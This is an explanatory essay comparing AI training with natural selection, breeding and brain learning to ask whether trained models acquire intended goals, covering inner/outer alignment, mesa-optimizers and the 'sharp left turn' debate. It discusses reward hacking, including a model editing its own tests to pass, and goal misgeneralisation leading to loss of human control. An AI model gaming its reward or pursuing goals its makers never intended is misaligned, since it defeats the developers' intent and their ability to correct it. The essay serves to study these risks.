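# Evolution, animals and the brain's reward system as guides to what goals trained AI will acquire

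## What is being compared when AI training is likened to biology

Developers train an artificial intelligence (AI) system by letting it produce something, scoring the result, and adjusting its inner workings so that it scores better next time, rather than by writing its goals into it line by line. There is no settled theory of whether an AI trained toward a goal in this way will end up holding that goal, so much of the argument draws on biology, where other processes have produced creatures with goals. Natural selection shaped humans for reproduction, yet many humans use contraception. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and trainers teach dogs to sit. Each human brain has inborn circuitry that marks some events as good and others as bad, and a child with that circuitry somehow grows into an adult who cares about particular people and projects.

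Some writers on AI safety predict from evolution, animals and the brain's reward system that trained systems will acquire goals their makers never intended, while others predict from the same cases that training will instil roughly what the makers reward. The two groups often use the same words for different things, so the parts of each comparison need separate names before anyone can judge it.

### How developers make a language model

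The AI systems being compared to biology are mostly large language models, which power chat assistants and, when given tools, agents that write software or browse the web. Each model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting these strengths when the model makes mistakes.

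Pre-training comes first, and it consists of prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then looks up which token did come next. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The penalty, or loss, is −ln(0.2), about 1.61. At a probability of 0.25 it would have been about 1.39. Gradient descent is the method for getting from the higher number to the lower one. For each weight w it computes the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss L would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

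new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers choose. Each step updates all the weights at once, and training repeats this step on many batches of text. The rule has no term for goals. It changes whatever weights produced the error, and any goal the network acquires must result from a very large number of these small changes. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a recent Anthropic model, puts the text in the training corpus at more than ten trillion tokens.

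This stage produces the base model, which is not yet an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues the pattern by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers therefore continue training the model on example conversations, with the same loss as before, until it answers questions.

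After that comes feedback. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many thousands of such picks the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score r. In the usual version the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

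Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so training balances high scores against staying close to that model. Lambert calls the reward in this setup "at best a proxy objective". He also describes a move from purely human data to feedback supplied partly by AI models.

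A newer kind of reinforcement learning scores answers with a program instead of a learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists the typical checks: a unit test for code, an exact match with a known answer, or a numerical measure of overlap. This suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is correct, but it still measures only what its programmer thought to measure. Verma reports a training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

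Outsiders can't easily tell how much each stage of training contributes to the finished model. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with an unusually open record, Lambert counts 147,000 hours of processor time for reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pre-training, or about 5%. He adds that the scale of this later training has grown dramatically since. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models and then use them all to teach one final model; Kimi K3 had nine such teachers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies publish limited detail about their most advanced systems, so comparisons between AI training and something in nature involve a process that outsiders know mostly in outline.

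### Intended goal, training objective, learned goal

In this debate, "the goal" can mean three different things. The intended goal is what the people shaping a system would want it to pursue. The training objective is the quantity that training optimizes, such as a loss or a reward. The learned goal is what the trained system tends to pursue, including in situations unlike its training.

Suppose two parents want their daughter to grow up to read for pleasure. This is the intended goal. They can't measure pleasure, so they pay her a coin for every book she finishes and keep count on a chart in the kitchen. That count is the training objective. Her brother has a chart too, and over the years she comes to enjoy being ahead of him, which is the learned goal. While she lives at home, the three are hard to tell apart because reading serves all of them. The differences show when she leaves for university,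 where there is no chart and no brother. If she had learned to love reading, she would keep reading, and if she had learned to want coins, she would stop unless someone paid her. She learned to enjoy being ahead, so she joins a running club with a league table.

The parents might have had a different problem earlier if their daughter had worked out that thin picture books earned as much as novels. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The running club is closer to goal misgeneralisation, where a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. She might also have come to love books even though the coins only ever paid for quantity. The learned goal would then have differed from the training objective but matched the intended goal. Whether a gap between the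 training objective and the learned goal is bad therefore depends on which of the two is closer to what the makers wanted.

### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the terms many writers use for these gaps. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective, which the paper calls the base objective, and what the programmers intend. Paying by the book was a failure of this kind. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the objective the trained system itself works toward, and the taste for beating a brother was an inner failure. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger informally described the inner problem as concerning the objective the model actually learns to follow.

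The 2019 definitions are narrower than everyday use of the words. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans and picks those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it runs no search; its designer optimized it to keep water in the bottle. When training produces a network that runs such a search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. A network that only applies learned rules of thumb has no mesa-objective, so the inner problem in this strict sense does not arise for it. They use a separate term, behavioural objective, for whatever a system's behaviour appears to aim at. "Learned goal" is closer to this looser notion, so one can ask what a dog or a language model tends to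 pursue without first proving that it runs a search.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes. It earns 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores, and the difference between them shows only when the surroundings change. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the door or, with equal skill, for the red objects. They call the first outcome robust alignment and the second pseudo-alignment.

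The same paper uses natural selection to illustrate how a trained system can differ from its training objective. The authors did not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny, and offered it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Later writers have made much stronger claims for it.

### Five shaping processes side by side

The biological cases differ from one another at least as much as they differ from AI training. In the rows below, "selective breeding" means that people choose which animals reproduce to get the traits they want, and "within-lifetime learning" means the changes experience makes to a brain between birth and death.

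| Process | Who or what does the shaping | What gets modified | What signal | How often it arrives | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Differences in survival and reproduction; nobody chooses | The mix of genes in a population | How many gene copies each organism leaves behind | In effect once per generation | Bodies, instincts, and brains that can learn |
| Selective breeding | A breeder, with natural selection still running underneath | The mix of genes in a kept population | The breeder's choice of which animals mate | Once per generation | A breed with the chosen traits, plus others that came along with them |
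| Animal training | A trainer | The brain and habits of one animal | Food, praise, pressure, or their absence | Many times per session, ideally within seconds of the act | Habits that last, at most, as long as the animal |
| Human within-lifetime learning | Inborn reward circuitry, together with experience and other people | Connections in one brain | Internal marks of good and bad, and errors of prediction | More or less constantly | An adult's knowledge, habits and values |
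| AI training | Developers, by way of gradient descent | The weights of a network | Prediction error, then scores from people, models or programs | At every token in pre-training; often once per answer in reinforcement learning | A set of weights, usually frozen before release |

Some of the rows nest inside others, so not all of them are competing alternatives. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether AI abilities might suddenly leap ahead, describes one generation of an animal species. Its members together perform many billions of steps of learning over their lives, and what they learned is lost when they die. Differences in reproductive success then slightly change the balance of traits in the species. Natural selection is thus a slow outer process that sets up a faster inner process, within-lifetime learning. This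 arrangement is called two-level optimisation.

Much of the disagreement over biological analogies for AI training is about what training should be compared to. Gradient descent can be compared to natural selection, because both change a population or a network until it scores better. It can also be compared to learning in the brain, because both adjust connections within a single system. If one focuses instead on the developers, who pick the data and rewards and start again when they dislike the result, training seems closer to the work of a breeder or a dog trainer.

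The column on frequency also doesn't show the difference in scale. A human generation takes 25 to 30 years, so natural selection completes three or four rounds per century in people. A pre-training run computes a separate error for each of trillions of tokens in a few months. Feedback is sparser in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a whole answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens, typically receives one score.

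### When a comparison can predict anything

A comparison can be accurate in many details without helping to predict what a future AI will pursue. To support a forecast, it should involve a similar mechanism and a clear intended goal on both sides, draw on many independent cases, and yield a prediction that could turn out false.

Similarity of mechanism matters only in the steps that turn a signal into a goal. Hardly anyone thinks predictions about an AI's goals depend on the difference between brain tissue and computer chips. They might depend on whether the signal changes a genome or the circuits that produced the behaviour, or on whether whoever is shaping the system can inspect the outcome and revise the signal. Listing shared features does not help much, because the dispute is over which features matter.

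AI developers and breeders can write down their intended goals, but natural selection intends nothing. Anyone who says that it failed to get what it "wanted" must first choose a stand-in for its goal. The usual choice is inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success at passing on its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. The same humans would be judged differently against another stand-in, such as the particular behaviours that spread genes in the ancestral environment. The choice also determines which gap the comparison can inform. If fitness corresponds to an AI's reward, human evolution is evidence about the inner gap, between training objective and learned goal. If a breeder's wishes correspond to a developer's wishes, the record of breeding is evidence about the inner and outer gaps together, and a good or bad result does not show which of them was responsible.

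One clear instance shows that something can happen, which is roughly how Hubinger and colleagues used evolution, but it gives almost no information about how often it happens. Because people share nearly all of their inborn circuitry, their agreement about, say, caring for children may be closer to one fact seen many times than to billions of separate trials. AI systems are not independent of one another either, because developers draw on much the same web text and, in a practice known as distillation, train one model directly on another's outputs.

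The prediction that "trained systems will partly resemble what we trained them for" cannot fail, because it is compatible with any result. The maze example is easier to test because it specifies the training, the changed surroundings, and two outcomes that different learned goals would produce. For a language model, a researcher could reward code that passes its tests, then give the model a task where it can edit the tests, and predict beforehand whether it will fix the code or change the tests. The prediction has to come first because someone who picks an analogy after reading how current models behave can nearly always find one that fits.

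## The argument from natural selection

The best-known prediction from biology is a pessimistic one. Its main advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness, even now that they understand what it is.
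3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. So a trained AI will not pursue what its makers trained it for.

Even if the first three steps are true, a single case better supports a fourth step that says "may well not" than one that says "will not". The comparison with AI training depends on how neural networks learn. The claims about selection and about what humans want concern only biology and people, and critics have disputed both.

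### Counting gene copies

An organism's fitness, in the simplest sense, is the number of surviving offspring it leaves. But a gene can also spread by making its carrier help relatives, who are likely to carry copies of the same gene. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such help pays. A gene for helping spreads if

rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is how closely the two are related. More exactly, r is the chance that a given gene copy in one of them is also present in the other through shared descent. For full siblings it is 1/2. Inclusive genetic fitness counts both routes. It takes the offspring an individual produces, leaves out any that it owes to the help of others, and adds the extra offspring it makes possible for relatives, multiplied by r.

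The table shows what happens to a single gene copy in three lives. A child inherits it from a parent with probability 1/2, and a niece or nephew shares it with probability 1/4.

| Person | Children who count | Chance that each carries the copy | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mother who raises three children | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| An aunt whose help lets her sister raise three more children | 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
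| A sperm donor with 200 biological children | 200 | 1/2 | 100 |

Suppose the aunt gave up one child of her own to help, and her sister had three extra children as a result. Hamilton's rule gives 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she gave up, so selection favours helping. Counting gene copies halves every number but gives the same result. She gains 0.75 copies through her sister's extra children and loses 0.5 through the child she never had. With two extra children she would break even. Children her sister would have had anyway do not count.

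The donor scores more than sixty times as high as the mother, for a few hours of effort and no child-rearing. A man who deliberately tried to maximize his inclusive fitness would soon notice this and pay clinics to accept him as a donor. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined populations of such agents. They would have sex only to reproduce, and eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a net drain on the family.

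### From evolutionary psychology to AI

The distinction behind the argument comes from a dispute among biologists. Many of them studied behaviour by asking how it raised an individual's fitness in its present circumstances. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990), who helped to found evolutionary psychology, objected that this gets the causes wrong. An organism receives its genes at conception, before it meets any of the conditions it will live in, so its inborn traits can only reflect conditions that its ancestors met. If its behaviour still serves reproduction, that is because the present resembles the past in the relevant ways. Tooby and Cosmides argued that people easily mistake the "goal" of evolution for the goal of the organism because feedback in evolution looks a little like goal-seeking and some mechanisms in the mind do seek goals.

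Yudkowsky brought this idea to a different readership with *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), whose title echoes a phrase from a later chapter by the same two psychologists. His example is the taste for sugar and fat. Fifty thousand years ago both were scarce, and people who liked them left more descendants, until everyone liked them. In a rich country today, the same taste can lead people to eat chocolate, gain excess weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children. Overeating hasn't been a problem long enough for selection to change taste buds in response. The essay is about people and doesn't mention AI.

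In 2022 Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which sets out reasons to expect disaster from advanced systems. Citing humans as evidence, he argued that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an internal representation of that loss that the AI will keep pursuing in unfamiliar conditions. In his account, the link between human wants and reproduction survived the start of farming and broke later, when contraception and much other technology arrived in a burst, far too fast for selection to respond. If AI follows the same course, good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence about what happens after a jump in ability.

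The fullest version of this argument is in chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The chapter's title, "You Don't Get What You Train For", is its conclusion. According to AI Frontiers' summary (2025), the book as a whole argues that building superhuman AI would by default lead to humanity losing control of it. The critical essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treats the comparison with evolution as the book's primary argument against alignment methods that rely on gradient descent.

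Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely entirely on the comparison with evolution. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. But they add that any method of growing a superintelligence would probably run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. On that view, human evolution is one example of a more general difficulty. It is also the only example in which such a process has produced a mind able to understand its own origins, so it matters whether they describe it correctly.

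### Whether people pursue fitness

World fertility fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to about 2.3 in 2023. A participant in the discussion of Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), an essay that defends the opposite view, gave the 2.3 figure and compared it with the 2.1 or so that keeps a population steady. Many developed countries are already below 2.1. Over those sixty years most of the world became richer and child mortality dropped, so people could have raised more children than their grandparents did, but they chose to have fewer.

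Contraception made it easier to limit family size, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone trying to maximize fitness would sometimes use it too, because spacing births or concentrating resources on fewer children can help more of them survive and reproduce. The wish to limit family size is also much older than the pill. Cannell notes that people were using something like condoms at least 5,000 years ago. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, have often resorted to infanticide. Bugos and McCarthy (1984) recorded it after 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Cheap contraception still changed a great deal, since a mother who resorts to infanticide has already borne the burden and danger of pregnancy, but it gave people a better way to act on a wish they already had.

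Sperm donation is a cleaner test because the donor gives up almost nothing and the recipients raise the child. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplementary essay *A lot of people want kids*, point out that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas fitness maximizers would pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for the chance to donate. Clinics need a limited number of donors, so most men could never have 200 children this way, but if men were fitness maximizers, that limit would make the queue to donate longer. Most tyrants, who faced fewer obstacles than other men, did not try to have thousands of children either.

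An obvious objection is that people do care about children, often more than about anything else. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, agrees but says that this is separate from caring about genetic fitness. He asks whether parents would think their children had lost almost all their value if the children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes. The supplement to the book gives a milder example, in which a treatment replaces the DNA in every cell with other molecular machinery, prevents all disease and leaves the personality intact. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually be delighted for their children to have it, even though it would be a total loss as measured by gene copies.

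Imaginary offers like these are not strong evidence by themselves. A person who said he would trade his eyesight or his children's company for more descendants would put off potential mates, so even a secret fitness maximizer might refuse. Soares tries to answer this objection in one example by offering to remove someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery and raise their attractiveness by exactly enough to make up for it. Adoption is better evidence because people actually do it. Couples who adopt an unrelated child spend decades raising someone who shares no more of their genes than a stranger does, and they don't regard this as a mistake about biology.

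Some people do come closer to pursuing fitness. A few sperm donors have fathered hundreds of children, and Cannell mentions the old nobility's preoccupation with bloodlines. *Some humans are fitness maximizers* argued that such people refute Soares, but its author later marked it as deprecated and stopped endorsing it. Wanting many heirs is also different from wanting to spread copies of one's genes by any means. A nobleman who cared about his line would usually have cared about legitimacy and the family name, neither of which is a factor in Hamilton's rule.

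The claim that humans don't pursue inclusive fitness is true, and the phrase "even now that they understand it" adds to it. Before modern genetics, nobody could have wanted to spread their genes, because nobody had the concept. Selection could act only through wants for things our ancestors could notice, such as food, a mate, or a baby's face, so it isn't surprising that humans have no inborn desire for fitness itself. It is more informative that biologists who can apply Hamilton's rule to their own families still want what everyone else wants.

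### Whether fitness was ever the target

Other critics reject the premise that selection optimized humans for fitness. In their view, selection works on traits, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. The peppered moth is the standard illustration. When soot from factories darkened England's trees, birds spotted pale moths more easily, and dark moths came to outnumber them. When the air cleared, pale moths became common again. Suppose that in the sooty years dark moths left four surviving offspring for every three left by pale ones. If offspring always had their parent's colour, the dark share would rise from half to 88% in seven generations. The ratio of four to three determines how fast the change happens but not which colour spreads, and after the air cleared the same ratio could have favoured the pale moths.

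By definition, whatever spreads through selection has the higher fitness. Someone who breeds moths for paleness gives the genes for paleness the highest fitness in the cage, but it would be odd to say that he is optimizing for fitness, since he only wants pale moths. The critics treat selection in the wild the same way. It favoured fur in cold periods and penalized it in warm ones, and among humans it favoured sexual jealousy, attachment to infants and much else. On this account, selection did not favour any single goal in humans, so there was no such goal for them to fail to acquire.

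But the breeding example reverses the order of causes. A breeder starts with a preference and chooses which moths reproduce. In the sooty woods, dark colouring spread because dark moths more often survived to reproduce, not because anyone preferred them. The favoured colour kept changing, but genes always spread by causing more copies of themselves. Similarly, when a program learns the board game Go by playing against itself, training may reward a tactic early on and stop rewarding it once opponents have learned the defence, but it rewards wins throughout.

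The critics still have a point that selection shaped hunger, lust, jealousy and tenderness toward infants, and never gave our ancestors a felt reward for gene copies. Each of these drives has its own history, and they conflict with one another. If they were the targets, humans are fairly good evidence that training instils its targets, because people still have all of them. Some critics therefore draw the opposite lesson from evolution. Selection favoured caring about one's children, and humans still do, even though they have moved from the savanna to cities. An AI trained to care about people might keep that care just as persistently.

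Defenders of the original argument can accept nearly all of this. The 2007 essay already said that the old drives had stayed the same while what they lead to had changed. How much the resulting behaviour changes depends on the drive. Blinking is hardly more than a fixed action, so a new environment doesn't change it. Curiosity and the fear of death specify almost nothing about how to act, so the behaviour they produce can change enormously when circumstances do. People have always hated disease, but nobody could eradicate one until the twentieth century. Eradicating smallpox required laboratories, mass-produced vaccine and international organizations, none of which an observer who had seen only foragers would have predicted.

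A forager who heard about the eradication of smallpox, however, would probably have cheered. The behaviour was new, but he would have recognized the motive. The human record therefore supports the claim that a drive can have very different results in a new setting. It gives much less support to the stronger claim, on which the pessimistic argument sometimes depends, that what people want has become unrecognizable. The example of contraception doesn't support that claim, because people who use contraception mostly still want sex, love and, in many cases, children.

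Soares agrees with the objection that evolution cannot want anything. He argues that natural selection is not coherent enough to have wanted descendants rather than genomes, and that people would not change their plans even if it had. He also warns that an AI might see human wishes the same way, as too muddled to count as clear goals and of little interest anyway. This is a fair reason not to take comfort from the objection, but it is not evidence that a trained AI would take that attitude, which would depend on its training.

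### Population size as the score

Cannell accepts that natural selection has a goal and argues that humans have met it very successfully. If evolution has anything like a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is), he writes, it must be something like the number of copies of a species' genes. By that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. There are over eight billion people, while gorillas and chimpanzees number in the hundreds of thousands. The failure that people fear from AI would correspond to a score of zero, with a species becoming so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out. That didn't happen to humans, and archaeologists have found no ruins left by earlier species to which it did. Cannell considers it irrelevant that many individuals use condoms, because only the species' total counts. He thinks evolution built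 several layers of protection into the species, including a conscious wish for descendants in some people.

The absence of ruins is weak evidence because, as far as anyone knows, only one species has reached the stage at which this failure could occur. Cannell himself notes that observers could exist only where the failure had not happened early.

The more serious objection is to using population size as the score. In the discussion below Cannell's essay, TekhneMakre argued that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which doesn't always make the population larger. Suppose a species reproduces by copying itself, and carriers of one gene always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers but make life harder for everyone around them. Non-carriers leave 1.2 offspring each when the gene is rare, 1.0 when half the population has it, and 0.8 when nearly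 everyone does. Carriers still do better than non-carriers at every stage, so the gene spreads to the whole population. By then each carrier leaves 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 offspring, and the species shrinks toward extinction. A gene that slightly handicaps its carriers but helps everyone else disappears, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

A milder version of this happens in forests. A plant that grows a trunk takes light from its shorter neighbours, so trunks spread. Once every plant has one, they all grow wood with energy that could have gone into seeds, and none gets more light than if they had all stayed short.

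Cannell replied that selection also works between groups and between species. A gene that ruins its hosts disappears along with them, which favours species with defences against such genes. Biologists know of defences against genes that spread at their host's expense. His opponents answered that most of selection's effect comes from competition between genes within a population, which is the process the pessimistic argument refers to. They called his measure a "retcon", a term from fiction for rewriting the backstory to fit a later plot. If the target of a search is chosen afterwards to match its most striking result, no search can ever count as having missed its target.

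The size of the human population is evidence against one kind of pessimism. People who don't care about gene copies have made an enormous number of them, so indifference to a training objective doesn't guarantee a bad score on it. But population size is a poor guide to what people want. It rose because farming, sanitation and medicine kept more people alive, and most of those who brought about these changes wanted food, health or money. The population could also still fall. Another participant expected groups with low birth rates to dwindle and groups with more children to replace them, so that selection corrects the error. That would take many generations, and cultures and technologies change much faster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect technology to widen the gap between what people want and what spreads their genes, with children who have no DNA as the extreme case, while a commenter on Soares's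 essay noted that settling the galaxy would spread human genes further than any other animal could spread its own.

The premise that selection optimized humans for inclusive fitness is true only in a weaker form. Selection kept the inherited drives that led, in past environments, to more copies of the genes behind them, but it never gave anyone fitness as a goal. The premise that humans don't pursue fitness is true almost as stated, because learning about genes has not led many people to try to make more copies of their own. Together, the premises provide one real case in which a process selected drives for their results, and the drives stayed the same when those results later changed. They don't provide a case in which selection favoured one drive but produced another, such as favouring parents who loved their children but producing parents who did not.

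## How evolution differs from training a neural network

The pessimistic argument also assumes that AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. Both processes improve a score through very many small changes, nobody designs the result piece by piece, and nobody can easily tell what goals the finished product has by looking at its parts. Critics of the comparison accept these similarities but object that selection changes the instructions for building a learner, while gradient descent changes what the learner knows and does.

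### What each process changes

In humans, one round of selection takes a whole life:

1. A child inherits a genome that differs slightly from other people's.
2. The genome directs the growth of a brain. It sets the rough layout, the rules by which connections change with experience, and the innate reward system, the largely inborn circuits that decide which events count as good or bad.
3. The brain learns for decades from whatever its owner sees, does, enjoys and suffers.
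4. Its owner leaves more or fewer surviving children than other people do, so some genes become slightly more or less common.
5. The owner dies, and everything stored in that brain's connections disappears.

Suppose a woman learns to find water under a dry riverbed, and this keeps her children alive through a drought. Selection then favours the genes that made her good at such learning. The location of the water is not stored in the genome, so her children will have to find it again themselves unless she shows them where to dig. Evolution and learning thus form a two-level optimisation, in which the slow outer process never modifies what the fast inner process has learned.

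Gradient descent directly changes what a network has learned. If a chat model insults a user during training and gets a low score, the training program changes the weights that produced the reply to make it less probable, and the next step starts from the changed weights. Natural selection can act against a man's learned rudeness only if the rudeness leads him to have fewer children. Even then, it can only favour genes for brains that are slightly less likely to pick up the habit.

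Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, made an extended case that differences of this kind ruin the comparison. (The earlier description of one generation of animals comes from a copy of the same essay.) Elsewhere he sorts the parts of both kinds of learner into three levels:

| What the level does | In a human | In a language model | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
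| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code | Selection in humans, developers in AI |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights | Within-lifetime learning in humans, gradient descent in AI |
| Applies it to the present situation | Patterns of firing | Activations, the temporary numbers inside the network | The current input |

Selection acts on the first row and gradient descent on the second, so treating them as counterparts means comparing changes at different levels.

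### Bytes and updates

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits into about 775 million bytes. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up nearly 870 times as much space as the genome.

Those weights are better compared to the connections in a brain. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and the genome has only 6.2 billion bits, or about one bit for every 16,000 connections. Some of those bits are also needed to build the rest of the body. The genome therefore can't specify each connection and has to supply general rules, leaving the rest to learning.

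A small set of instructions can still have a large influence. One line of training code that reverses the sign of the reward would change nearly everything a model learned afterwards. A genome is too small to store an adult's particular beliefs and plans, but it could still have a large effect on what the adult ends up wanting.

Pope also compared the speeds of the two processes. He assumed, conservatively in his view, that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

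2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

He estimates that each person goes through about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to complete one step. He then assumes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters its lasting culture. That part equals about 126,000 updates, so he concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

Both the update rate and the one part in 10,000 are assumptions. The calculation also counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope thinks a brain update probably accumulates more information, but selection acts on many genes across a whole population, so a generation of selection could accumulate more. If a generation were worth a thousand brain updates, culture would still be about 126 times as fast as evolution. The figure of 100,000 is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion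 that culture is much faster holds even if the assumptions are far off.

An AI developer who copied evolution would start a huge number of networks from scratch, train each for billions of steps, make one small change to the training code, and delete all the networks. Nobody does this, because it would waste nearly all the computing power. Developers do search for good settings, but using relatively little computation. Pope points out that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He also mentions a research method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on an inner learning loop as on the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

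These differences matter for goals as well as for speed. A human brain learns from sweetness, pain and praise, which selection tied only loosely to fitness. In AI training, the objective acts directly on the network that will end up with the goals, so developers have much tighter control than selection had. But the network can still learn a goal they didn't intend. The maze agent learned to seek red things instead of doors through a single level of training, with no outer process like evolution. Goal misgeneralisation of this kind can therefore happen even if evolution is a poor comparison for AI training.

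### Ice cream

Yudkowsky has often used ice cream to illustrate how training in one environment can produce unexpected wants in another. Ice cream combines sugar, salt and fat in a way that no food our ancestors knew did, and it suits our inherited tastes better than the foods that shaped them. Similarly, an AI might come to prefer something its developers never thought of, once it could obtain or make it.

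Pope argues that the forager who never tasted ice cream and the child who queues for it today are two training runs, not one trained system in two environments, because their brains learned from different experiences. He explains the child's taste with ordinary reinforcement learning: she eats ice cream, her inborn circuits register a reward, and she becomes more inclined to seek it out. If she never received the reward, she would not acquire the habit. On this account, the lesson for developers is simply not to reward an AI for doing things they don't want. Pope admits that this is harder than it sounds, because developers often use learned reward models without knowing exactly what those models will score highly.

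But the forager's and the child's brains grew from nearly the same genetic instructions, and newborns react with pleasure to sugar before they have learned anything about food. The two are much like copies of one pre-trained model that developers then train on different data. The copies will differ, but much of what they share will come from the common starting point.

The brain's reward circuits also changed little between the old environment and the new one. Selection tuned them on foods such as fruit and honey, and they now respond to ice cream, which didn't exist then. A reward model does something similar when it gives a high score to an answer unlike any that its annotators rated. Ice cream therefore illustrates a failure on unfamiliar inputs, but the failure is in the reward system. The child learns what her brain rewards her for learning. The example shows a problem for developers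 whose reward model scores the wrong things, but it is weaker evidence that an AI rewarded for the right things will suddenly want something else after training ends.

A fairer test of Yudkowsky's point would use an adult who had grown up foraging and first ate refined sugar at forty. He would be a trained system in new surroundings, but his brain would keep learning as he ate it, whereas developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release.

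### The sharp left turn

Soares and Yudkowsky also use human history to predict when alignment will fail. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that at some point an AI's abilities will spread far beyond what its developers trained it on, into fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It may not need separate training in each field, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares calls this transition the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI's good behaviour will not spread along with its abilities. As a precedent, he cites humans, who did not adopt genetic fitness as a goal even after they could reason about it.

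On this view, a weaker AI's good behaviour would break down when the AI found options that training had never included. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review, says the claim describes particular dynamics that could break a system's good behaviour while its abilities grow, but readers keep mistaking it for the observation that abilities have so far generalized better than good behaviour.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that experience corrects false beliefs but has no comparable way of correcting goals. A hunter who is wrong about where the deer drink will fail to find them, and the habits of reasoning that would have corrected his mistake also work for chemistry and rocketry. But if someone competently pursues the wrong goal, his plans succeed and he gets no sign that the goal is wrong.

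Optimists reply that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still object to others making one. If training can give an AI human preferences, those preferences will already cover many things that nobody yet knows how to do, so they might cover more than the AI can do.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. An AI can predict human preferences accurately without acting on them, but the optimists' argument requires it to act on them. Yudkowsky's contrast is weaker during training than afterwards, because developers' feedback corrects bad behaviour that appears in the situations they score. Feedback can't correct what an AI would do with options that neither it nor its developers have thought of yet, so much depends on how quickly such options appear and whether anyone is still giving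 feedback when they do.

### Whether culture explains the human leap

Pope argues that the human leap had a cause peculiar to evolution. In his account, our ancestors' mental abilities rose smoothly as their brains grew larger or more efficient. These gains made little difference for a long time, because most of what each generation learned was lost when its members died. Once people could pass on a useful share of it through culture, learning built up from one generation to the next. Brains had always learned far faster than selection, so Pope thinks this accumulation fully explains the leap.

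An AI developer who wanted to produce a leap for the same reasons would, he says, have to do three things:

- create an inner learner whose own training signal makes no mention of human values
- give this inner learner billions of times more optimization than the outer process
- let it run without supervision or interference

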